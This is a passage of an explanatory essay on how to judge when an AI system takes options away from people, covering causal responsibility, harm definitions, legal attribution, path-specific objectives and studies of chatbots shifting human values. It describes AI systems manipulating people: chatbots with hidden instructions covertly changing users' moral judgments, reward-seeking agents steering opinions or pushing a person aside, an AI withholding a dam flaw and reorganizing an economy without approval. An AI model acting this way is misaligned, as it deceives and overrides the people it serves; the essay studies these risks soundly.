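Designers could avoid this by using "normal" to mean what the AI has permission to do, however often it does it. But they would still have to decide whose permission counts and whether to apply the latest rules or those in force when the AI was switched on, so the theory that was supposed to replace the baseline would need one too.

It may be better to argue about defaults than about what would have happened without AI. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that defaults are partly subjective, but they treat the equations, which describe what would happen under each change, as objective. They add that people can defend or criticize a default with reasons, as a lawyer must in court. A rule about what an AI may do before an election is also easier to write and inspect than a forecast of fifty years without AI.

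### Degrees of responsibility

Being a cause is all or nothing, but contributions to a vote vary in importance. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. If a proposal passes by 6 votes to 5, changing any one of the six winning votes defeats it, so k is 0 and each voter's responsibility is 1. If it passes 11–0, five other people must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

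The same calculation works for a briefing that changed some of the votes. Suppose a council of 11 decides whether to close options 1 and 2, with no newspaper involved.

| Result | Votes the briefing won over | Other votes that must change | Responsibility of the briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8–3 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 11–0 | 1 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 11–0 | 3 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 11–0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

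In the fourth row, the result without the briefing would have been 8–3, and three more votes would have to change to defeat the proposal.

According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure roughly matches how people divide responsibility. Computer scientists also use it to explain the output of AI systems. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) describes how to apply it to a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The measure can score each input by how many other inputs would have to change along with it to change the category, without access to the program's internals.

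For the briefing that preempted the newspaper, the AI's responsibility again depends on which imagined worlds we allow. If we allow one where the newspaper has a campaign ready but stays silent, k is 0 and the AI's responsibility is 1. If we rule that out as unreasonable, we also have to suppose that the newspaper had no campaign ready. This further change makes k 1 and the AI's responsibility 1/2.

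An AI planning its next action does not know all this in advance, so Chockler and Halpern define blame as the responsibility an agent should expect given what it believes. If the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the newspaper has a campaign ready, and we use the stricter rule, its blame for the briefing is

0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7

An AI that never checked what its actions might do could get very little blame under this formula. Chockler and Halpern note the same problem with a doctor who doesn't know a drug's side effects, and a court might instead judge the doctor by what they should have known. An AI's designers could judge the AI by the same standard.

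Responsibility also shrinks when a large influence is split into small ones. Eleven messages that each won over one councillor in an 11–0 vote would each have a responsibility of 1/6, while a single briefing that won over all eleven would have a responsibility of 1. Designers can prevent this by treating everything one AI sends as a single variable, but they have no obvious reason to combine messages sent by eleven different companies.

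### Two definitions of harm

Losing an option does not always harm anyone, and an AI that only needs to avoid harm might have more freedom to act. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but only the second treatment kills patients who would have lived without it, and they make up 10% of the total. Richens and colleagues measure this as

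harm = the expected value of max(0, U(default action) − U(actual action))

where U is how well things go for the person, and the expectation is over what would have happened under the default. The harm is 0 for one treatment and 0.1 for the other. Recovery rates alone cannot reveal the difference, so an AI needs a causal model to calculate it. Richens and colleagues then subtract λ times the harm from the AI's objective, where λ sets how strongly it avoids causing harm. The result closely resembles a loss-only penalty with a no-AI baseline, with λ in place of β.

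*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses actual causation instead. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than some default level of utility. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack, and the bombing kills everyone in the camp. The refugees would have died anyway, but Beckers and colleagues think the drone clearly harmed them.

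We can compare the definitions on the briefing, giving each open option a value of 1 and looking only at options 1 and 2.

| Definition | Default | Harm from the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues' formula | The AI stays silent | None: both options close either way, so the harm is max(0, 0 − 0) = 0 |
| Beckers and colleagues | A utility of 2, with both options open | Yes: the briefing causes a utility of 0 |
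| Beckers and colleagues | A utility of 0, the level without the AI | None: the outcome is no worse than the default |

Richens and colleagues say that some complicated cases need a version of their measure that takes account of the path from action to outcome, so their simple formula is not their full account of preemption. The formula is still practical because an AI can use it to compare uncertain plans. The definition by Beckers and colleagues discussed here gives only a yes or no, though they develop a quantitative version elsewhere.

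Both definitions need a default, but of different kinds. Richens and colleagues choose an action, such as giving a placebo or following standard medical practice. Beckers and colleagues choose a level of well-being, and count it as a strength that people can disagree about it. In their example, a patient dies because an AI missed a tumor that a doctor would probably have found. The family compares the death with what would probably have happened under a doctor's care. The hospital replies that the AI is more accurate than doctors overall, so the death should be compared with what could have happened under its policy of using the AI. On their account, both sides can agree about what caused the death and still disagree about the default. For humanity's options, the family's argument resembles the case for using a world without AI as the baseline, while the hospital's would excuse almost any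 loss if the AI had a good overall record.

### The choice of variables

Halpern's definition gives a verdict relative to a model, and people can describe the same events with different models. Take the case in which the briefing and the campaign both ran and either was enough. Here are three ways to model it:

| Extra variable | Equation for the vote | The briefing | The campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
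| None | V = max(B, N) | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| C = N × (1 − B), "the campaign alone decided it" | V = max(B, C) | A cause | Not even part of one |
| A = B × (1 − N), "the briefing alone decided it" | V = max(N, A) | Not even part of a cause | A cause |

All three models predict the same vote for every combination of briefing and campaign, so no experiment on those combinations could show which is right. Halpern gives a similar example with lightning and an arsonist's match. He considers the result an advantage, because adding a variable shows which part of the process the modeller cares about. That is reasonable for a philosopher, but a company that builds the AI and also models its effects would have an obvious reason to prefer the model in which the AI didn't cause the change.

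Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is the right one, and says the best anyone can do is show that it is useful. The dependence on the choice of variables is less of a problem if the modeller has no stake in the answer and must publish the model before knowing the verdict.

### The cost of computing causes

Checking the second condition means looking for a set of variables to hold fixed. With 10 other variables there are 1,024 possible sets, and with 40 there are about 1.1 trillion. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. His version of the definition is still easier to compute than the earlier ones.

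For software, restricting the question can make the computation manageable. *AUDITA* (2026) describes a system that uses the modified definition to identify which messages caused a failure among several AI agents working together. The system first removes commands whose effects never reached the outcome, then grades the remaining causes by responsibility. It searches exhaustively, but only within a small slice of the incident. It can also test its counterfactuals by changing a message and replaying the incident under otherwise identical conditions, provided that the models are open, the simulation uses the same random numbers and the replays run one at a time on an idle server.

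The equations for the briefing assume that the newspaper would have run its campaign and that the campaign would have worked. We can't replay the election to check these guesses, which are the same kind that made the no-AI baseline hard to estimate. The causal test requires less of this knowledge in one respect, because it concerns particular events rather than a whole alternative history. Halpern's models also exclude feedback, in which two variables affect each other. Modeling an AI that learns from the voters it persuades would therefore require separate variables for each point in time, and the number of sets to check would grow quickly.

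### When the AI is a cause of everything

If most newspapers, companies and voters use the same AI, almost every large decision will depend on it in some way. The newspaper in the example might have written its campaign with the AI's help. Under the but-for test alone, the AI would then be a cause of the vote, whichever message reached the voters. A score that counted every such loss would hold the AI responsible for nearly every option that closed, which is close to using the present-state baseline.

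Halpern and Hitchcock offer a way to limit this. In a nineteenth-century Irish case, *Regina v. Faulkner*, a lit match set fire to rum on a ship, the ship burned, Lloyd's lost a great deal of money, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. The court ruled that carelessly lighting the match was not a cause of his death. In Halpern and Hitchcock's model, the match led to the death only because of several unusual circumstances, such as the rum and the executive's unstable state of mind. The financial loss depended on fewer of them, so they grade the match as a weaker cause of the death than of the loss. By the same reasoning, an AI that once corrected the spelling in a minister's letter would be a very weak cause of the law that followed.

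That works well for a single remote contribution, but gradual disempowerment would consist mostly of such contributions. If millions of small handovers together leave people unable to run their food supply, grading each one as negligible would hide the loss as effectively as a moving baseline does. A regulator could instead treat the use of AI across the whole food supply as one variable. Changing that variable would probably change the outcome, so the whole deployment would be a cause even though no single handover was. But this would give little help to an AI deciding whether to accept the next handover, because refusing it would leave the total almost unchanged.

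## When a human decision still counts as the humans' own

An AI can help cause the result of a vote that is still the voters' own decision. Similarly, a friend who recommends a house helps cause the sale, but the buyer makes the decision. If an AI's score counted every lost option it helped to cause, an honest answer to a voter's question could lower the score as much as a lie. Determining whether people closed an option themselves therefore requires a test of whether the decision was their own, as well as a test of what caused it.

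### Free, informed and deliberate acts

Courts have long needed such a test, because several people often contribute to the same harm. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out a principle behind many rulings. If a person's free, informed and deliberate act follows someone else's conduct and is intended to bring about the result, courts usually attribute the result to that person and not to the earlier conduct. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. As the flames are about to die out, another man deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that the second man caused the forest fire, even though it would not have happened without the cigarette.

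The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, relied on this principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. The Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man was an adult who knew what he was doing and chose to inject the drug. They listed exceptions for the young and the vulnerable, and for people acting under duress, necessity, deception or mistake. An older case, *R v Michael* (1840), involved two of these exceptions. A mother gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine for her baby. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old child gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder because the nurse did not know what was in the bottle and the child was too young to understand.

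If the AI's briefing on options 1 and 2 was accurate, the voters knew an AI had written it, and nobody threatened them, then closing those options was the voters' own act. Counting every option the AI helped to close gives a loss of 4, and leaving out these two reduces it to 2. If the briefing hid that people lived in the valley, the voters were not informed, so both options count again and the loss is 4.

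Hart and Honoré's condition about intention prevents the AI from claiming the same excuse for options 4 and 5, even though businesses freely chose to adopt its reorganization of the economy. The businesses meant to cut costs, and none of them meant to end two ways of life. Likewise, a manager who hands one more task in the food supply to an AI doesn't intend that nobody will be able to run the food supply thirty years later. The principle therefore doesn't automatically excuse drift, even when every step was voluntary.

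Another exception applies to people whose job is to prevent the later act. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole the owner's jewelry. The theft was the thief's free choice, but the decorator still had to pay, because guarding against thieves was the reason he should have locked the door. Similarly, an AI whose job is to keep an election secure would be responsible if it let someone else deceive the voters.

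Critics can object that the chain of causes doesn't break. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the briefing is still an actual cause of the result, however free and well informed the voters are. This is a good objection to calling the principle a theory of causation, but an AI's designers can still use the principle for the narrower purpose of attributing decisions.

The principle also assumes that a persuader can rarely predict what another adult will do with an argument. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, whom the Lords quoted in *Kennedy*, wrote that urging people to act does not cause them to act in the way that lighting a stove causes a kettle to boil. He was writing about human persuaders. The more reliably an AI could predict each voter's response, the more its briefing would resemble a physical cause like the stove.

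### Removing the reason to change people's minds

Hart and Honoré's test depends on the condition of the person who decides. Designers can also change what the AI stands to gain from the decision. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide an agent's world into two parts. The "delicate" part is anything that is hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage deliberately. Their example is a person's political beliefs, since it may be wrong for a designer to rank them at all. The rest is "robust", meaning that an ordinary reward is adequate.

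An agent has an incentive to control people's opinions whenever a causal path runs from its actions, through those opinions, to its reward. Leaving opinions out of the reward doesn't help if changing them makes something else easier to achieve. The proposal is to calculate the reward as if that path did not exist:

ordinary score of action a = expected U(a, Z_a)

path-specific score of action a = expected U(a, Z_ā)

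U is the total reward and Z is the delicate state. Z_a is the delicate state that would follow from action a, and Z_ā is the one that would follow from a default action ā. The AI still counts all of its action's effects on the robust part of the world.

In the simplest test, an agent earns a reward for reaching an ice cream. The long way gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. When the person's position is delicate, the agent scores the short way as if the person were still standing there. That makes the short way worth 0, so the agent takes the long way.

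Suppose, using the same numbers, that an AI in the valley would earn a reward of 10 for electricity from a dam that voters have to approve, and 1 for a smaller supply that needs no vote. Most voters oppose the dam. An ordinary AI would try to win them over and then build it. An AI that treats their opinions as delicate gains nothing from campaigning, because it calculates its reward as if they still opposed the dam. If they come to support the dam for their own reasons, the AI builds it.

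To calculate the score, designers need a reference value for the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three, and each resembles a baseline or forecast from earlier sections.

| Reference for people's opinions | How designers obtain it | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulate how opinions would develop from now on under a default policy they trust | The moving baseline, if the default policy is to do nothing |
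| State baseline | Apply a rule for how opinions usually change | A forecast of natural preference shifts |
| Fixed state | Hold opinions at their present or initial value | The present-state baseline, if designers use the initial value |

The path-specific score, however, doesn't penalize departures from the reference, so even with a fixed reference state, the AI has no reason to stop people from changing their minds. But after fifty years, an AI that still used opinions from the day it was switched on would be planning for the public of fifty years earlier.

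Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of how people would have changed. Experiments can't show this beyond a single step. A dam, for example, both produces electricity and changes what people think of dams, and no experiment can fully separate the two effects on later rewards. Whatever baseline designers choose, it must not depend on the AI's current action, or the incentive returns.

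### Influence without a motive

Removing an AI's incentive to influence people does not stop it from influencing them by accident. When the researchers made the ice cream agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then took the short path, which was now clear. An AI that accidentally changed voters' minds could benefit in the same way, because their new opinions would be part of the starting point for its next step.

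Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated recommender systems, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. They treated users' preferences as delicate and loyalty to the service as robust, reasoning that a company may earn loyalty but should not try to reshape tastes. All three references slowed the change in preferences without much loss of accuracy. But the simulation assumed that people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their tastes. Accurate recommendations changed them faster because an accurate system shows people the same topics repeatedly.

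The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already think for themselves among many competing influences. They add that this could fail if the content that most interests someone also happens to radicalize them. Proving that a system is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which takes only one example.

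Two experiments from 2026 bear on whether human values are like the puzzle box. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate influence. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral the acts in various scenarios were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9, with higher numbers for greater immorality. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The participants rated the scenarios again straight afterwards, and 47 did so once more after 14 to 16 days.

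| Conversation | Before | Straight after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot favored a stricter view (26 participants) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot favored a more lenient view (47 participants) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 participants) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Judgments still differed two weeks later. According to the abstract, the effect grew, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant in either direction. The effect on how severely participants would punish the acts was weaker and inconsistent.

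Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people rate the same thing twice, so some of the shift may have happened without the chatbot. The neutral scenarios are a poor check on this, because their average rating was near the middle from the start. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a replication that assigned the direction of the chatbot's argument at random would be more convincing.

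Participants rated the two chatbots equally likable and equally convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that the participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. By Hart and Honoré's standard, the new judgments were not fully informed, because the participants did not know one chatbot had a goal. The fact that the judgments lasted doesn't alone show whether they were the participants' own, because a person who had learned something from an honest argument would also give a different rating two weeks later.

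In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested what happens when the AI has no instruction to persuade. In their preregistered experiment, 200 US adults gave written advice on three real dilemmas that each set personal interests against obligations to others. They completed a values questionnaire after each one. 150 of them discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

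People who had a conversation gave more weight to personal interests than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the change was in the importance they gave to values such as achievement and power. By the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost disappeared. How favorably people rated their AI did not predict how far their values shifted.

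This is some evidence against stability, at least over a few minutes. The researchers did not score which course of action the advice favored, so the result doesn't show that anyone made a different decision. Conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading, so some of the effect might come from thinking about the dilemma for longer. Even a brief shift could matter in a vote on a permanent change, though, because the valley would stay flooded even if voters' priorities returned to normal the following week.

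### Learning and distortion in real conversations

A change of values can also be what a person wants from a conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to separate this from harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. In one of their examples, which is close to the valley vote, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead them about what lives there, pressure them into putting economic needs above the environment, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position. The paper calls these distortions of reality, value judgment and action, respectively.

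The researchers used another AI model to classify the conversations. Under its instructions, a value judgment counts as actually distorted only if the user took on a moral view from the AI and later expressed regret or discomfort about it because of the AI's influence. This excludes "genuine moral learning", in which someone reflects on the AI's perspective and feels the resulting view is authentically their own, and cases where someone's judgment changes because the AI corrected a factual mistake. The instructions treat "I've decided" as a sign of learning and "you convinced me" as a possible sign of distortion. The classifier cannot record a distortion if the transcript doesn't link the change to the AI.

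In that week's conversations, the classifier found no actual distortion of value judgments. It found actual distortion of beliefs about reality in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. It found severe *potential* for distorted value judgments, where users systematically handed moral questions to the AI, in 0.01% to 0.1% of conversations.

The zero is weak evidence that such distortion is rare. Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, and someone who regrets a decision may never return to tell the AI. A larger problem is that the rule relies on regret. Someone whom an AI had influenced completely would feel that the new view was their own, and the classifier could mistake the change for learning. The findings on false beliefs suggest this is a real concern, since most users who had adopted them expressed continued belief and no regret. The study also gives no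 count of genuine moral learning, so it can't show whether such learning is more common than distortion.

Still, the rule allows for a case that the experiments leave out, in which an AI changes someone's values and those values remain the person's own. Whether such a change came about legitimately depends on more than how the person feels about it afterwards.

### Why the control groups do not scale up

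The neutral conversations in the Hong Kong study show that time and repeated questions alone did not shift the average rating. In the American study, comparison with a fixed text shows that a conversation had an effect beyond that of reading AI-written considerations. Neither comparison shows what values people would have had in a world without AI. The American control group also read AI-written text, and Sharma and colleagues had no control group.

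For a whole society, the comparison is even harder, because people who never use AI hear its arguments from people who do. Comparing users of different AIs would not solve this, because the AIs may all have similar effects. Rahman and colleagues found that all three systems shifted people in the same direction by similar amounts, so comparing ChatGPT users with Claude users would have shown almost no difference.

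Influence in a shared direction also matters more in an election than in one person's life. Suppose, as an extreme case, that votes on a proposal depended only on how people weigh personal interests against social ones, and that this weighting followed a bell curve. If an AI shifted everyone's weighting by 0.4 standard deviations in the proposal's favor, support would rise from 50% to about 66%. Real votes depend on much else, so the effect would probably be far smaller. But an influence common to millions of voters doesn't cancel out the way random influences on individuals tend to. Each voter could honestly describe the decision as their own even though the AI's influence had determined the result.

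### Four cases

**Information requested.** A decision most clearly remains the voter's when she asks a factual question, such as how many homes the dam would flood, and the AI answers correctly. She chose the question, can check the answer, and is better informed than before. With open questions, this is less clear. Every conversation in the American experiment began with a request for the main things worth weighing, and the AI's selection may have helped to shift people's priorities. If the voter asks how to vote and follows the answer, she has still acted freely, but the AI has done most of the deliberating. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring is not disempowering in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors. It becomes a problem if the advice leads her away from her own values.

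The AI volunteered the briefing, so it chose the topic, timing and audience. If the briefing is accurate and openly labelled, under Hart and Honoré's principle the vote is still attributable to the voters. The path-specific objective causes a difficulty here, because a briefing is meant to change what people believe. If all beliefs count as delicate, the AI gets no reward for informing anyone. Designers could treat factual knowledge as robust and values as delicate, and reward the AI when voters answer factual questions about the dam correctly, whichever way they vote. The AI would still choose which facts to teach, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is itself a difficult ethical choice.

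**A technology that changes what people want.** Suppose the AI develops cheap indoor farming. Ten years later, few people want to farm the valley, and a majority votes to flood it. The vote is their own because nobody deceived or pressured them, even though the AI helped change what they wanted. Cars and contraception also changed what people wanted. If such changes meant that people's later choices weren't their own, very few modern decisions would belong to the people who made them, which is hard to accept.

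The path-specific objective would stop the AI from developing indoor farming *in order to* make people give up the valley. With a fixed reference, the AI would value the technology only for how well it served people's present wants. But those wants would still change as a side effect, and the change could be large. Attributing the final vote to the voters also doesn't settle who closed the option. If indoor farming had already bankrupted every farm in the valley, the vote only confirmed a loss that the AI had caused.

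**An AI that stays silent.** The AI knows that the rock under the proposed dam is unsound but says nothing, and the proposal passes. The voters acted freely but without a fact that might have changed their minds, so the decision was less fully theirs than it could have been. As with the unbuilt reservoirs, much depends on whether the AI had a duty to act. If it has briefed voters before every election for thirty years, they will reasonably take its silence to mean nothing is wrong, and the effect is close to deception.

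Under the path-specific objective, the result depends on the default action. If the default is silence, keeping quiet changes nothing by definition, so the AI can benefit from the voters' ignorance. If the default is a full and honest briefing, the AI has to calculate its reward as if the voters knew about the rock, so it gains nothing by hiding the fault. It still has no incentive to mention the fault, so designers would have to add a separate duty to warn.

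## Protecting the processes by which people change their society

An AI that could tell when a decision was the voters' own could look at how each option was closed off, and might not need to compare the options in two worlds. With a process baseline, any outcome is acceptable if it came about in an acceptable way. The AI protects elections, courts, open debate and the other ways people change their society, rather than a list of options.

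In the running example, a fair vote closed options 1 and 2, so neither counts as a loss. Options 4 and 5 do count if the AI reorganized the economy without anyone's approval. The loss is then 2, the same as under the no-AI baseline, but small changes to the example can make the two approaches give different results.

| What happened | Loss under the no-AI baseline | Loss under the process baseline |
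|---|---|---|
| A fair vote closes 1 and 2, and the AI closes 4 and 5 without approval | 2 | 2 |
| The same, but a competitor would have closed 4 and 5 anyway | 0 | 2 |
| The same as the first row, but voters approved the reorganization after an open debate | 2 | 0 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI lied to voters, who would have closed 1 and 2 anyway | 2 | 4 |

This baseline requires a record of what happened instead of a forecast of fifty years without the AI. The drought, rather than a human process, closed option 3, so the baseline would count no loss if an AI let it close, unless preventing droughts was part of the AI's job.

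### Judging a situation by its history

The best-known argument for this approach is about property. In the chapter *Distributive Justice* of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguishes two ways of judging who owns what. End-result principles (often called end-state principles) depend only on the distribution, so if one person has ten and another has five, swapping their holdings makes no difference. Historical principles also depend on how people came to have what they have. Nozick points out that nobody judges a prisoner's situation without asking whether he committed a crime.

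In Nozick's own historical theory, people are entitled to what they acquired fairly from nature or received fairly from someone entitled to it. Anything that arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just, much as valid reasoning from true premises yields only true conclusions. But Nozick notes that although a conclusion is true if someone *could* derive it validly from true premises, a distribution isn't just merely because it could have come about fairly. A thief isn't entitled to what he stole just because his victims could have given it to him. By the same reasoning, an AI can't excuse closing an option by showing that people would have voted to close it.

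In his main argument against end-result principles, Nozick imagines that society has reached whatever distribution the reader thinks best. A million basketball fans then each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, and everyone else still has what they had before. If the first distribution was just, it is hard to see what is unjust about the second. But the second no longer fits the favored pattern, and keeping to the pattern means stopping people from spending their money this way or taking back what they paid. Nozick concludes that nobody can maintain a pattern without continuously interfering in people's lives.

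A list of options recorded at switch-on is a pattern in this sense, and the vote on options 1 and 2 upsets it as the ticket sales do. Nozick's argument explains why the AI in that case had a reason to stop the vote. It is a weaker objection to looser standards. Schmidtz (2012) argues in *Nozick* that principles that judge a distribution at a single moment have a major problem, but that not all patterned principles judge this way. An AI told to keep a reasonable range of options open over a generation would need to interfere much less than one that checked a fixed list every day.

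The argument also depends on a just starting point. Nozick accepts that theft, fraud and slavery helped shape present holdings, and that a complete theory needs a principle for putting this right. He asks how far back such a principle should reach and says he knows of no thorough treatment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he never developed his theory further or replied to its many critics. The process baseline has the same gap, because an AI that checks only the steps taken after it is switched on accepts the results of every earlier unfair step.

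### Results that are fair because the procedure was

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), John Rawls separates procedures by whether there is an independent standard for their results. When people divide a cake, the standard may be that equal slices are fair, and making the person who cuts it take the last slice reliably produces them. A criminal trial also has an independent standard, which is whether the defendant committed the crime, but no trial procedure always reaches the right verdict. A series of fair bets has no such standard. If nobody cheats and everyone plays voluntarily, the players' winnings are fair, whatever they are. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice.

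Rawls says the great practical advantage of pure procedural justice is that people only have to get the institutions right, without tracking everyone's changing circumstances and judging each result separately. That would suit an AI that has no agreed ranking of possible futures. But Rawls adds that people must actually carry out the procedure, and that the institutions around it must already be just. Fair bets between a rich man and someone who must gamble to eat would not meet these conditions.

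He also treats political procedures as closer to trials than to gambling, because a legislature can follow a just constitution perfectly and still pass an unjust law. A vote to enslave a minority would be wrong even if officials counted it correctly. The process baseline therefore can't rest on the claim that whatever voters choose is right. A better defense is that people disagree about which futures are good, and an AI should not settle the disagreement for them. That defense covers the vote on the valley, but not a vote to enslave anyone.

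### Values that change, and an AI that can change them

Designers can't avoid judging procedures by having the AI do whatever people want if the AI can change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, and the assistant has to decide which of the two instructions to follow.

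Their model extends the usual one in reinforcement learning:

- s is the state of the world.
- θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes values, beliefs and emotions.
- An action a by the AI can change both s and θ.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the rating that a person in state θ gives to the step from s to s′.

The same person can therefore give the same event two different ratings. In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates the theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who rates them at 100. If the AI then does nothing, he returns to his original state. Suppose the AI shows him theories three times in a row, and doing nothing counts as 0.

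| Whose ratings count | First time | Second time | Third time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

An AI that maximizes Bob's ratings at each moment will convert him, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his initial dislike. An AI that uses his initial ratings will leave him alone. But if he had started as a believer, that second AI would keep him believing, and would convert him back if he ever stopped.

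Judging outcomes by people's initial values can even push them away from those values. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. An AI that judges everything by his original ambition encourages him to become a poet, and continues even after he comes to rate every step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose values count at which moment.

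| Notion | Values that judge what happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Values at the end, applied to everything | The AI gains even more by changing values, since earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | Values at the start | It can lock values in or, as with Derek, drive people away from them |
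| Natural shifts reward | Values the person would have had at each moment without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve on those values, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current values, provided the AI leaves their natural development unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | Current values, with the AI looking one step ahead | Some influence, such as clickbait, pays off at once, and the AI is less capable |
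| Privileged reward | One set of values that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set, and it can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values the person could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. It allows a course of action π only if

expected rating of π under θ ≥ expected rating of doing nothing under θ, for every θ the person could reach

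Among the courses of action that pass, the AI picks one that it cannot improve for any θ without making things worse for another. Good tutoring might qualify, if the pupil would approve of it both before and after the lessons. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies, because the original Bob objects to seeing any theories. In the valley, the AI could not help build the dam if voters who love farming and voters who have lost interest in it would rate the dam in opposite ways.

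The paper concludes that each of the eight either rewards unwanted influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful. They also depend on a choice of baseline, because the paper defines influence as any departure from the way a person's values would have developed if the AI had always done nothing. This is the no-AI baseline applied to values.

The strongest reason to look at processes comes from Carroll and colleagues, who point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence in the model seem desirable. Suppose that, instead of showing Bob conspiracy theories, the AI takes him through exercise sessions. He hates them when unfit, loves them when fit, and loses his fitness if he stops. The ratings could be identical, yet many people would want the AI to encourage him. No rule that uses only the ratings can allow the exercise and forbid the conspiracy theories.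 Part of the difference is that the theories are false. The rest may depend on how the change happens, including whether Bob knew what to expect, agreed to it and could stop.

Each of these toy examples shows only that a notion can fail, not how often it would. The researchers also suggest letting people rate changes from one set of values to another, which might bring some facts about process into the model. A process baseline requires difficult judgments about which influence is acceptable. For now, the researchers see a trade-off between making such judgments and adding value cautiously, at the risk of favoring inaction.

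### Marks of legitimate change

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* (2023) is the most direct attempt to say what makes a change of values acceptable. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by how a change came about, whatever the new values are.

Ammann's examples all end with someone loving jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it too. Finley comes to love jazz by watching videos that a recommender system keeps suggesting. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate and Finley's somewhere in between. She explains the difference by how far people direct the process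 themselves and whether they can slow it, stop it or change course.

This standard would sometimes rule out good changes. In reply to a reader, Ammann accepts that it would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. She thinks giving up the standard would risk much worse outcomes, but calls her account a starting point.

Work on institutions adds requirements that matter more for a society than for one listener. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that a decision is legitimate only if it follows appropriate procedures, responds to the people it affects and remains answerable to public or professional norms. An AI could classify every benefit claim correctly and still fail this test if claimants had no real way to challenge the rule. The condition that people be informed comes from cases such as the one with hidden facts about the valley.

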